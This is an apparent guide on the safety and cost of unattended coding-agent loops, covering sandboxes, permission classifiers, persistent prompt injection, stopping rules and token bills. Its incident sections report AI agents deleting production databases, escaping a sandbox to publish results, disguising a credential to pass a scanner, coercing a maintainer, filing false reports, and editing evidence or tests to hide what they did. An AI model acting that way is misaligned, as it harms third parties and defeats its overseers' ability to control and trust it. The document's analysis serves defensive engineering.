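Tests and reviews check the code an agent writes, but they can't undo what its commands have already done, such as deleting a database or sending a password to a stranger. Approval prompts normally guard against this, but they don't suit a Ralph loop because one unanswered prompt could stall an interactive session overnight.

According to Anthropic, since version 2.1.302, Claude Code run with `-p` and no permission mode set denies every call that needs approval instead of waiting. The agent can read the project but can't edit it or run the tests, so a loop would keep starting agents that achieve nothing. Farr skips permissions and relies on a sandbox instead. He assumes the agent will eventually be compromised and plans for the damage it could then do.

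### Permission modes

Claude Code has six permission modes, and they suit a loop to very different degrees:

| Mode | What Claude may do without asking | In an unattended loop |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files and run read-only commands | Can't build anything |
| `plan` | Explore the project and propose changes | Can't save `fix_plan.md` |
| `acceptEdits` | Edit files and run simple file commands in the project | Needs extra rules for tests and commits |
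| `dontAsk` | Whatever the user's rules allow | Works if the rules cover every command the agent needs |
| `auto` | Whatever a second model approves | Works, but some actions fail |
| `bypassPermissions` | Almost anything | Works, with hardly any checks |

The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag selects the last mode. Even in this mode, Claude Code enforces rules that forbid particular commands, and it stops `rm` and `rmdir` commands that it recognises as targeting places such as the user's home folder. But the check can miss such commands, and a Python script could delete the same folder without using `rm`.

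Pocock uses `acceptEdits` inside a Docker sandbox for his unattended script. People who use this mode or `dontAsk` have to write rules for the commands the mode doesn't cover, and they can easily make those rules too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 43 percent of active command-line users had rules like "allow any Python command", which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing everything.

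Codex has separate settings for what commands can reach and when it asks for approval. OpenAI explains that in the `workspace-write` sandbox mode, Codex can edit files and run routine commands within the project, while `danger-full-access` removes the limits. The approval policy `never` stops approval requests in either mode, so a loop can combine it with `workspace-write` to run without them and still keep the sandbox limits. Network access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Users can also have a reviewer agent answer the approval requests.

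### How well people and classifiers judge commands

Turning off permission prompts removes less protection than it would if people read them carefully. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 percent of prompts, and in August it reported 97 percent. Most of the commands were probably harmless, but users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them, so they do refuse things when they pay attention.

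Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier, the second model that approves or blocks actions, caught 89 percent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the owner of a real database might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product beats manual approval.

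The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this keeps the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. In a Ralph loop, the user's message is the prompt file, so the classifier uses that file to determine what the user wants. If the file forbids deploying, the ban applies on every pass, whereas in a long session compaction can remove such a ban from the conversation.

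In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. If an agent attempts ten such actions over a long project, the classifier has about a 16 percent chance of stopping all ten (0.83^10), assuming its errors are independent.

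When the classifier blocks an action during a `-p` run, Claude receives the reason and tries another approach. In an interactive session, permission prompts resume after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A `-p` run has nobody to prompt, so it continues without the blocked action.

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex has a narrower job, because it judges only actions that need to leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720, and Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials. In a test on synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent. It does not review harmful actions inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

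A classifier is much better than no check, but it still lets some dangerous actions through. For a loop that runs every night, it is safer to consider what would happen if the agent ran the worst command available to it.

### Three accidents

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It treated the volume as if it belonged only to staging. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the recent backups, which were on the same volume.

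The agent could do this because it had a token intended for a limited function. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the token gave broad rights across PocketOS's infrastructure, and Railway's interface required no confirmation. A three-month-old backup survived, and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, spent hours with customers reconstructing the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. Neither report mentions a change to Railway's tokens or interface.

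The second accident involved Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev, against Claude's advice, had Claude Code set up a new website on the same infrastructure as an existing one, DataTalks.Club. Grigorev forgot to supply the state file, Terraform's record of what already exists, so Claude created duplicates. When he added the file later, Claude ran a command that destroyed everything listed in it, including both websites, a database with 2.5 years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups.

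Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. Grigorev then turned on deletion protection, moved the state file off his computer and planned to test database restores regularly. He also stopped letting the agent run Terraform, and now reviews each plan and runs destructive commands himself.

In the third case, from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment and destroyed a database, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Backups restored only part of the data, and Antipov treats the case as a lesson in the consequences of giving an agent unlimited rights.

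None of the reports describes a Ralph loop. The agents were working for people who had given them access to production systems. A loop with the same access would have more chances to make the same mistake, and a new agent might continue the work before anyone noticed the damage.

### Files

An agent running under the user's account can normally reach everything the user can, including private documents, browser cookies and the SSH keys that give access to other computers. It might delete the wrong folder or read a password file while looking for a way around an error.

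The simplest restriction is a container, an isolated environment with its own file system, that holds only the project. It takes preparation, because the person also has to put in the compiler, test tools and settings already installed on their computer, or each new agent will waste part of its pass looking for them. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is lighter and blocks writing outside the project, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes it as allowing reads, so the person should check that it also blocks reading from folders containing secrets.

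A container doesn't help if the agent's files later run outside it. Many programs automatically run scripts, such as git hooks and editor tasks, from a project folder. If the container shares that folder with the person's computer, the agent can change a script inside the container and the person can trigger it outside. Claude Code protects folders such as `.git` and `.vscode` partly for this reason, but not in `bypassPermissions` mode. Giving the container its own copy of the repository avoids sharing a folder, though the person should still check scripts and settings before opening the resulting code elsewhere.

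### Network

An agent with unrestricted internet access can download harmful software or send the project's files anywhere. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. An agent with open network access could send out any secrets it can read, and one with open file access could tamper with files outside the sandbox to escape and reach the network.

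The usual restriction is an allowlist, a list of addresses the agent may contact, enforced by a proxy server outside the sandbox. OpenAI uses one for its own Codex agents and requires approval for unfamiliar addresses. In an unattended loop, nobody is there to approve them, so the agent can't open a documentation page that the user forgot to list. Some passes will fail for this reason, and the user has to check the failures and decide which addresses to add.

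An agent can leak data even through an approved address. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had to be able to contact Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher disclosed an attack in which hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload the user's files there with the attacker's key. The proxy approved the destination, and the files went to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own credential. A loop that is allowed to contact GitHub has a similar weakness, because GitHub also hosts strangers' repositories.

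### Credentials and spending

Any password or token inside the sandbox is available to the agent and to every program it runs. The PocketOS case shows that a token's label can be misleading, so whoever runs the loop should test what the token permits before starting. Farr recommends supplying only the keys the task requires.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox is safer still. Claude Code's web version does this for git by giving the sandbox a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch, then adds the real GitHub token. But without real credentials, the agent can't test the program against a live payment service or customer database. It has to use test accounts and invented data, so some faults will appear only after a person connects the real service.

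An agent's credentials also partly determine how much it can spend. An agent with cloud access can rent servers, and duplicates like the ones Claude created for Grigorev can cost money until somebody removes them. A loop seldom needs cloud access, but it does need to pay for the model. It should have its own key with a spending cap, though it will then stop when it reaches the cap.

### Deploying, publishing and deleting

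A person can use git to reverse a bad commit, but not to undo the deletion of a customer database or the publication of a secret. Some people accept this risk and let the loop deploy. h0bb3's prompt, for example, has each agent merge its own change, deploy it and check the result before exiting, and h0bb3 ran it with permission checks skipped.

A more cautious arrangement lets agents propose changes on a separate branch and leaves merging and deploying to a person or another system. This adds delay, so the branch drifts away from the main code while it waits for review, and problems that occur only in production are discovered later. Where an agent needs to change live data, deletion protection and backups under a different account limit the damage.

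A separate branch doesn't protect production if pushing to it triggers a deployment. Many projects run automatic workflows on GitHub after every push, sometimes with production credentials. An agent that can edit a workflow could use those credentials even if they aren't in its sandbox. Workflows on the loop's branch should therefore have no access to production credentials, and the agent's token shouldn't be able to change workflow files.

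### Prompt injection that survives a restart

Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly follows an instruction in something it reads, such as a web page, an error message or a library's documentation. A loop that takes its work from a public issue tracker is especially exposed because anyone can open an issue.

Newer models resist most such attacks. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode, and an average of 0.09 percent succeeded in `bypassPermissions` mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83 percent succeeded with automatic review and 19.03 percent with full access. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

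These figures are less reassuring for a loop, because its agents may read the same text hundreds of times. On another benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time with a single attempt, but 5 to 6 percent of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt each one.

Restarting the agent removes injected text from its context window, which would normally end the attack. But if the agent has copied a harmful instruction into `AGENT.md`, each restart loads it again, and it looks like one of the project's own rules. Anthropic calls this "persistent memory poisoning" and names `CLAUDE.md`, Claude Code's project instructions file, as one place it can happen. The auto mode classifier that checks the agent also reads `CLAUDE.md`, so a false instruction there could mislead both the agent and the classifier.

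One countermeasure is to restore the instruction files before every pass:

```
approved=$(git rev-parse HEAD)
while true; do
    git checkout "$approved" -- PROMPT.md AGENT.md
    cat PROMPT.md | claude -p --dangerously-skip-permissions
done
```

The script records the current commit when it starts, after the person has read both files. Any changes that agents make to those files last for only one pass. Discarding those changes also discards useful lessons, so the person has to find them in the git history and keep them. The script should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

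Injected text can also be in the plan, the specifications or code comments, and agents need to edit at least some of these. As with a false note, deleting the injected text isn't enough, because later work may depend on it. After an injection, the person running the loop should also replace any credentials the agent could reach.

An attack can also come from the prompt file itself. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like a routine task but included a request to send out cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The request appeared to Claude to come from the user. Anyone who copies a Ralph prompt from the internet should read all of it before running it.

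### Malicious and invented packages

Coding agents often install packages, which are libraries published by other people. A package can run code with the same access as the agent, either during installation or when the tests load it. An attacker may take over a well-known package or publish one under a similar name. Language models also sometimes invent plausible names for packages that don't exist. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds without an error that would reveal the mistake.

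An allowlist doesn't stop an agent from installing a malicious package, because the package comes from the same registry as the good ones. Auto mode doesn't fully prevent this either. By default, it allows an agent to install any package listed in the project's dependency files, and the agent can usually edit those files without review.

A stronger restriction combines a lock file, which records the exact version and fingerprint of each approved package, with a private registry that offers only those packages. If the agent needs a new package, it adds a request to the plan and works on something else. A person then checks whether the package has a good reason to exist, who maintains it and how long it has been available. This review could delay a feature for a day, so it helps to choose the main libraries before the loop starts. Checking a package's code doesn't rule out prompt injection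 in its documentation.

### A container for the photo program

The photo program from the earlier example needs very little access. Suppose it is written in Python and its repository is on GitHub. A person could start the loop in Docker, a program that runs containers, like this:

```
docker network create --internal loop-net
docker network connect loop-net proxy
docker run --rm --network loop-net \
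    --env HTTPS_PROXY=http://proxy:3128 \
    --env-file loop.env \
    photo-loop ./loop.sh build 20
```

The first command creates a network with no connection to the internet. The second connects it to `proxy`, a container that is already running and has internet access of its own. The third starts the loop in a container with Claude Code, Python and a fresh copy of the repository, using an ordinary user account. It shares no folders with the person's computer. The proxy allows only these addresses:

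```
api.anthropic.com
github.com
pypi.org
files.pythonhosted.org
```

The last two belong to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. `loop.env` contains a capped key for the model and a GitHub token, but no production secrets. GitHub can limit a token to one repository but not to one branch, so a GitHub rule has to reject the token's pushes to any branch except `ralph`. It should also reject force pushes, which could overwrite the loop's earlier commits.

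| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes every file it can reach | The pushed commits survive |
| The agent installs a package from PyPI | The installation works |
| The agent opens a documentation website | The proxy blocks it |
| The agent pushes to `main` | GitHub rejects the push |
| The agent tries to publish a package on PyPI | It has no credential, and the proxy blocks the upload address |
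| An injected instruction tells the agent to send the code to an unknown server | The proxy blocks it |
| An injected instruction supplies a token for a stranger's GitHub repository | The agent can upload the code there |
| A malicious package runs during the tests | It can read the code and both credentials |

The last two rows show gaps. A git proxy like Anthropic's would close the first and keep the GitHub token out of the container, and a private registry would make the second much less likely. Whether these fixes are worth the trouble depends on the code. For a small open-source program they probably aren't, since the code is already public and the person can cancel both credentials in a few minutes.

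The agent also needs photos to test the program on. A few copies in the repository are enough, so the real collection can stay outside the container.

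## When to stop, and what a run costs

Huntley's one-line script never ends by itself. If nobody stopped it after the agents had finished the photo program, it would go on starting new agents all night, and each of them would use tokens and might change code that already worked. Most people therefore add a stopping rule. Any of the common rules can stop a loop too early or too late:

| Stopping rule | Too early | Too late or never |
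|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of passes | The project needs more passes | The agents finished long before |
| Completion phrase | The agent writes it while work remains | The agent never writes it exactly |
| Empty plan file | The plan left something out | Agents keep adding items |
| External test | The test is too weak | No correct program can pass the test |
| Budget | The money runs out in the middle of a change | A cheap loop keeps changing finished code |
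| Passes that change nothing | Agents need several passes to investigate a fault | Agents keep undoing each other's changes |

A fixed number of passes is the easiest stopping rule to add. In its plugin's documentation, *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, Anthropic recommends it as the main safety mechanism. The user has to set the number, since the default is unlimited according to *Muse ralph-wiggum*, Open Skill Index's copy of the documentation.

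A loop needs a budget as well as a pass limit, because one pass can contain any number of requests. Tech Trenches' *The Slot Machine That Codes*, a critical essay about who pays for loops, cites a bug report from June 2026 in which Claude Code's subagents started their own subagents, up to fifty levels deep. One session used the user's whole five-hour allowance, four million tokens, in under five minutes. A limit of one pass would not have prevented this.

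The weakness of a completion phrase is that the agent decides when to write it. The plugin matches only one exact phrase, so it can't accept both "SUCCESS" from an agent that has finished and "BLOCKED" from one that is stuck. An agent with an impossible task can end the loop early only by claiming to have finished.

Agents also write the plan, so an empty plan may be a less objective stopping signal than it seems. The developer enerrio has each agent implement the first unfinished task, mark it as completed and exit, and expects the loop to end when no tasks remain. The script has to check for this, because a bare `while` loop starts another agent whether or not the plan is empty. Huntley often responds to an empty plan by running another planning pass.

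An external test works well when the task is narrow. Tech Trenches describes a developer who had an agent repair unreliable tests until the full set passed twenty times in a row. Over a weekend, spurious failures fell from about 12 percent of runs to under 2 percent. Twenty passes in a row is a much stricter requirement than the three in Zarar's loop. A set of tests that fails 12 percent of the time has an 8 percent chance of passing twenty times in a row (0.88^20).

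### Recording how a run ended

A person who finds a stopped loop in the morning needs to know why it stopped. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* names five end states:

- **Success:** the software meets the goal.
- **No-op:** there was nothing to do.
- **Blocked:** the agent needs something it can't get itself, such as a password or a decision.
- **Stalled:** several passes have made no progress.
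- **Exhausted:** the loop has used up its passes or its money.

In a public catalogue of fifty loops, 74 percent named their end states. A single author classified the loops without running any of them, so the figure doesn't measure how well they stop.

This script for the photo program reports all five states, and reports an error separately:

```
~/checks/finished.sh && { echo "no-op"; exit 0; }
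idle=0
for pass in $(seq 20); do
    before=$(git rev-parse HEAD)
    cat PROMPT_build.md | claude -p --dangerously-skip-permissions ||
        { echo "error"; exit 1; }
    ~/checks/finished.sh && { echo "success"; exit 0; }
    [ -f BLOCKED.md ] && { echo "blocked"; exit 2; }
    if git diff --quiet "$before" HEAD -- src; then
        idle=$((idle + 1))
    else
        idle=0
    fi
    [ "$idle" -eq 3 ] && { echo "stalled"; exit 3; }
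done
echo "exhausted"; exit 4
```

`finished.sh` tests all the acceptance criteria and, like the earlier `run.sh`, sits outside the project. The prompt tells the agent to create `BLOCKED.md` if it needs help, and the person deletes that file before restarting the loop. The script counts a pass as idle if it committed no change to the source code. Edits to the plan don't count, because an agent could keep rewording the plan without making progress.

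An error must not count as success, because people or other programs may act on the result, for example by merging the code. This mistake is easy to make. A script that stops when the test output contains no lines with "FAILED" will also report success if the test program crashes before running any tests.

A script that ignored errors could go through all twenty passes during an outage without doing any work, then report "exhausted", as if the task had been too hard. Tech Trenches reports that several of Anthropic's models were down for close to six hours on 2 June 2026. The script above stops at the first error, which is safe but could waste a night over a brief network fault. Waiting a few minutes and retrying, up to some limit, would be more practical.

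### When a loop runs too long

Huntley describes the result of a loop as under-baked, baked, or "baked with unspecified latent behaviours", which he says are sometimes quite nice. The best-known example is post-quantum cryptography support that nobody had asked for, reported by Dex, who heard Huntley talk about "overbaking" at the meetup in June 2025. The anecdote is believable but second-hand, and Dex doesn't identify the project or describe how the feature got there.

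Huntley's prompts make such additions likely, and a cryptography library is, on its own, a reasonable addition to a programming language. The building prompt doesn't cover the case where no work is left, and the planning prompt lets agents write specifications for libraries that seem to be missing. Each planning pass can therefore add requirements, which the building passes then implement.

Even if an extra feature works, somebody has to review it, later agents have to read it, and those agents have more code to break. The person running the loop can reduce the problem by using the prompt to forbid features that aren't in the specifications and to tell the agent to exit without changes if every criterion is already met. If they want to keep an unrequested feature, they should add it to the specifications, or a later agent may remove it as unnecessary.

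### Repairing or resetting

Sometimes a loop stops with code that no longer compiles, and more passes don't fix it. Huntley then either runs `git reset --hard`, which returns the project to an earlier commit, or writes prompts to rescue the current code.

Whether to reset or repair depends mostly on how much good work came after the fault. A reset loses only one pass if the last pass broke the program, but if the fault is thirty commits old, a reset loses everything the agents have built since, so a repair is worth trying first. Git's `bisect` command finds the commit that introduced a fault by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range, which takes about five tests for thirty commits. A repair is also worth trying when hundreds of compiler errors have one cause, such as a renamed type.

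A failed repair can make the code worse, so repairs should have their own limit. For example, the person could allow three repair passes and then reset.

`git reset --hard` doesn't remove untracked files, so the next agent's `git add -A` would commit them. If the loop has already pushed the bad commits, the server will reject the older version unless the person forces the push, which the GitHub rule in the photo program's setup forbids. A new commit that reverses the bad ones avoids the need for a forced push. The person should also change whatever caused the fault, since the same prompt and specifications could easily produce it again.

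### Where the money goes

Most of a coding agent's cost comes from text it has already seen, because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs by eight models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. According to Smith's *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (2026), the study found that agentic tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as code chat, and that the high cost came from input rather than output.

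If a session starts with s tokens and grows by g tokens per turn, then over n turns the harness sends:

```
n × s + g × n × (n − 1) / 2
```

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If a 60-turn pass starts with 20,000 tokens of context and adds 1,000 per turn, it ends near 80,000, and the harness sends about 3 million tokens in total. Over ten such passes, the harness sends 30 million. In a single 600-turn session with the same growth, the context would reach about 620,000 tokens and the harness would send 192 million, more than six times as many for the same number of turns.

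Caching makes both much cheaper. The provider keeps the part of the conversation it has already processed and charges less when the next request begins with exactly the same text. Compaction also makes the long session cheaper. In the following table, the compacted session shrinks to 30,000 tokens whenever it reaches 170,000. Prices differ between models, so the table assumes $5 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones, with no charge for storing them:

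| Design | Tokens sent | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passes of 60 turns | 30 million | $150 | $18 |
| One session of 600 turns, with compaction | 58 million | $290 | $32 |
| One session of 600 turns, without compaction | 192 million | $960 | $99 |

The agent's own output costs extra. If it wrote 400 tokens per turn at $25 per million, each row would go up by $6.

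Restarting is cheapest here partly because the example assumes a new agent needs no extra turns to understand the project. If each agent needed 20 extra turns, the ten passes would send 48 million tokens, and most of the advantage over compaction would be gone. Caches also expire after a period without use, so a slow test suite can mean paying full price for the next request. The user also pays for subagents' tokens.

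### Real bills

Peter Steinberger, the developer of the AI agent OpenClaw, ran up the largest well-known bill. In May 2026 he posted a screenshot showing $1,305,088.81 of OpenAI usage in 30 days, which OpenAI, his employer, paid for. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that the usage comprised 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests from about 100 Codex agents run by a team of three. Steinberger said that turning off Fast Mode, a quicker and more expensive setting, would have reduced the total to around $300,000.

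The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* calls this the most concrete public figure for autonomous coding at scale. However, the screenshot behind it came from CodexBar, a tool Steinberger made himself, according to briefs.co's *OpenClaw's Creator Spent $1.3 Million On AI Tokens In One Month* (2026). The figure is also a poor guide to the cost of a single Ralph loop, because his agents worked in parallel on jobs such as reviewing proposed changes, removing duplicate bug reports and looking for security holes.

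Requests on the bill averaged about 79,000 tokens each, and a million tokens cost an average of $2.16, or about $0.50 without Fast Mode. At the lower rate, the ten passes in the table would cost $15, close to the $18 calculated with caching.

At the other extreme, somebody reportedly used Ralph to complete a $50,000 contract for $297. The French technology site Clubic (2026) traces the claim to a screenshot that Huntley shared and VentureBeat reported on. The contract was for a first working version of a product, and the $297 paid for API usage. Huntley's post mentions only an unnamed engineer who used Ralph on a contract with "the wildest ROI". Nobody else can check the claim without the client's name, the code or an invoice, and it isn't clear who paid the $297.

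The $297 figure is plausible, since at the example's prices it would buy about 120 passes, including output. But it leaves out the engineer's time, and according to the conversation that Clubic quotes, the result came from a lot of guidance as well as a lot of Ralph. Comparing $297 with $50,000 therefore sets one expense against the price of the whole job.

Many users pay for a subscription instead of paying per token. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison used a tracking tool to estimate that his 30 days of Claude Code and Codex would have cost $2,180.16 at API prices. He paid $200 for two subscriptions. Business Today's *This startup CEO spent $13,000 AI bill on OpenAI's Codex* (2026) reports that Dan Shipper, chief executive of Every, had a Codex bill of $13,000 in one month, the highest AI bill he has paid. Both men's figures are self-reported, and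 neither is for a Ralph loop.

Who pays for a run affects how much waste people tolerate. Pike, in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, quotes an OpenAI article that puts the cost of a failed attempt at close to zero, and points out that employees of AI companies don't pay for their tokens. He also warns that wasteful work can go unnoticed when agents run in the cloud. The same could happen with a loop that runs overnight.

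These totals don't measure how much usable work the money bought. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* recommends measuring the cost per accepted change, the money spent divided by the number of changes that survive checking. Suppose ten passes on the first night cost $24 and produce eight accepted changes, or $3 each. If ten passes on the third night cost the same but produce only one accepted change, that change costs $24, and the loop has probably run out of useful work or got stuck.

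## Supervising a loop that runs without approvals

A stuck loop wastes money and can become unsafe. Each new agent starts with the same prompt and meets the obstacle that stopped the last one. If there is no permitted way past it, the loop can only move forward when an agent tries something it has no permission to do.

### Pressure from a repeated goal

Suppose an agent working on the photo program needs sample pictures in an unusual camera format, and the proxy blocks the website that has them. A careful agent writes down the problem and exits. The script then starts a second agent, which hits the same block and may exit too. The eighth agent notices that the proxy allows GitHub and downloads the pictures from a stranger's repository, which nobody has checked. The tests pass and the loop continues. If the agent records this workaround in `AGENT.md`, later agents may treat it as the normal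 way to get files.

A blocked agent can take a forbidden route without being malicious or unusually determined. If each blocked agent has a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent over 20 passes and 63 percent over 100.

How much this matters depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose each pass has a probability p of completing an item properly and a probability q of completing it by a forbidden route. If the loop moves on after whichever happens first, the chance that the item was completed improperly is:

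```
q / (p + q)
```

With q = 0.01, this is 3 percent if p = 0.3 and 33 percent if p = 0.02. If no agent can complete the item properly, any success is improper. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes both probabilities stay the same from pass to pass.

In an ordinary session, an agent that meets an obstacle can ask the user for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped on its own in interactive sessions, it did so to get missing credentials or access in 12 percent of cases and to request approval before acting in 11 percent. Anthropic considers these stops an important form of oversight. In a basic Ralph loop, nobody answers the agent's questions, and the next agent starts without them in its context.

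Agents can also cause harm by accident, rather than in response to an obstacle. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. According to TechBriefly (2026), her large inbox triggered compaction, which removed the instruction to wait, and the agent deleted more than 200 emails. A Ralph loop has some protection against this kind of accident because each new agent receives the whole prompt.

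It also differs from prompt injection, where someone other than the user supplies the harmful instruction. Here the goal is the user's own, and the agent may know it is breaking a rule. Repeating the prompt restores a forgotten rule, but it also repeats the goal that breaking the rule would serve.

### Evidence from long-running agents

The best evidence comes from incidents in 2026, none of which involved a Ralph loop. Most happened during tests, some with safeguards turned off. Like a Ralph loop, the agents in these incidents pursued a fixed goal for a long time, could run commands, and had nobody approving each step.

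OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) has the clearest example. OpenAI gave a public benchmark to an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. Participants in the benchmark train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and OpenAI's model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitting the results publicly.

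Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up on the submission. A Ralph loop could make such models more persistent, because the script starts another agent when one gives up. The later model's instructions conflicted, so its behavior is less clearly disobedient, but it still bypassed a barrier meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the improvement and later used it.

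In another case, a security scanner stopped the same model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner and told the user why. OpenAI points out that each step of such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome. After these incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other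 two in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI names persistence as one cause. Another was a mistake in some prompts, which led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended limits. This is the situation in which p is close to zero. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the information they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the incident. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI can't be certain when they understood that their actions were real.

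One part of the incident closely resembles a Ralph loop. An agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The agents shared no conversation, but one agent's improper work still helped the next, as it could through the plan file in a Ralph loop.

The July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved several OpenAI models. OpenAI says that during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

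Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, describes Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October that its agents had submitted a federal form against instructions, used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying, and sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. In thousands of test runs, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them 19.2 percent of the time. The rate in ordinary use could be very different, depending on how often agents meet tasks like those in the test.

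ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes evidence from ordinary use. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, studied more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 incidents in which agents or other AI systems acted against users' intentions or concealed what they had done. People may be more likely to share a transcript when something goes wrong, so these figures don't show how often such incidents happen.

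One of ITWeb's examples is a software developer in Melbourne who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class. He asked his agent whether it could move him up. It told him that it already had, by cancelling the booking of the person in first place, and it couldn't undo the cancellation.

In the case closest to everyday programming, which happened inside Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Anthropic says that auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next, but in an unsupervised loop no user would have been there to answer.

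### The case for Ralph loops

Most Ralph loops are probably much less dangerous than the systems in these incidents. An agent that ports a library in a container, with no valuable credentials, can do little harm to anyone. Ronacher notes that the tasks that loops do well, such as ports and security scans, mostly transform existing code or produce results that nobody needs to keep for long.

Anthropic's figures on agents in general are also reassuring. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, and 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. But Claude classified the calls, and the sample covers all kinds of agents that use Anthropic's public API. Nobody seems to have done a similar count for Ralph loops, so the claim that most of them do narrow work in a container is a guess, though a reasonable one.

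The evidence on containment is mixed. AISI's agents didn't break out of their sandbox, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports, but they didn't need to because they already had internet access. OpenAI's model got around its sandbox.

Another argument for Ralph loops is that they are easier to audit. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* describes the method as replacing conversation history with versioned artifacts. An auditor can read the prompt, the plan and every commit in order, whereas a compacted session might be missing the important part.

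This is plausible but apparently untested. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* is a position paper, and its author ran no loops for it. A fair test would give some auditors the files from a loop and others the full transcript of a single session, then compare how many hidden violations each group found and how long each took.

Git also records only changes to files. It doesn't show that an agent read a password, contacted a server, or changed a test and restored it before committing, as Sonnet 5.5 did in Ghosh's experiment. An agent may also alter the evidence. In AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged the malicious code. A Ralph loop is therefore easy to audit only if it also keeps logs that the agent can't change.

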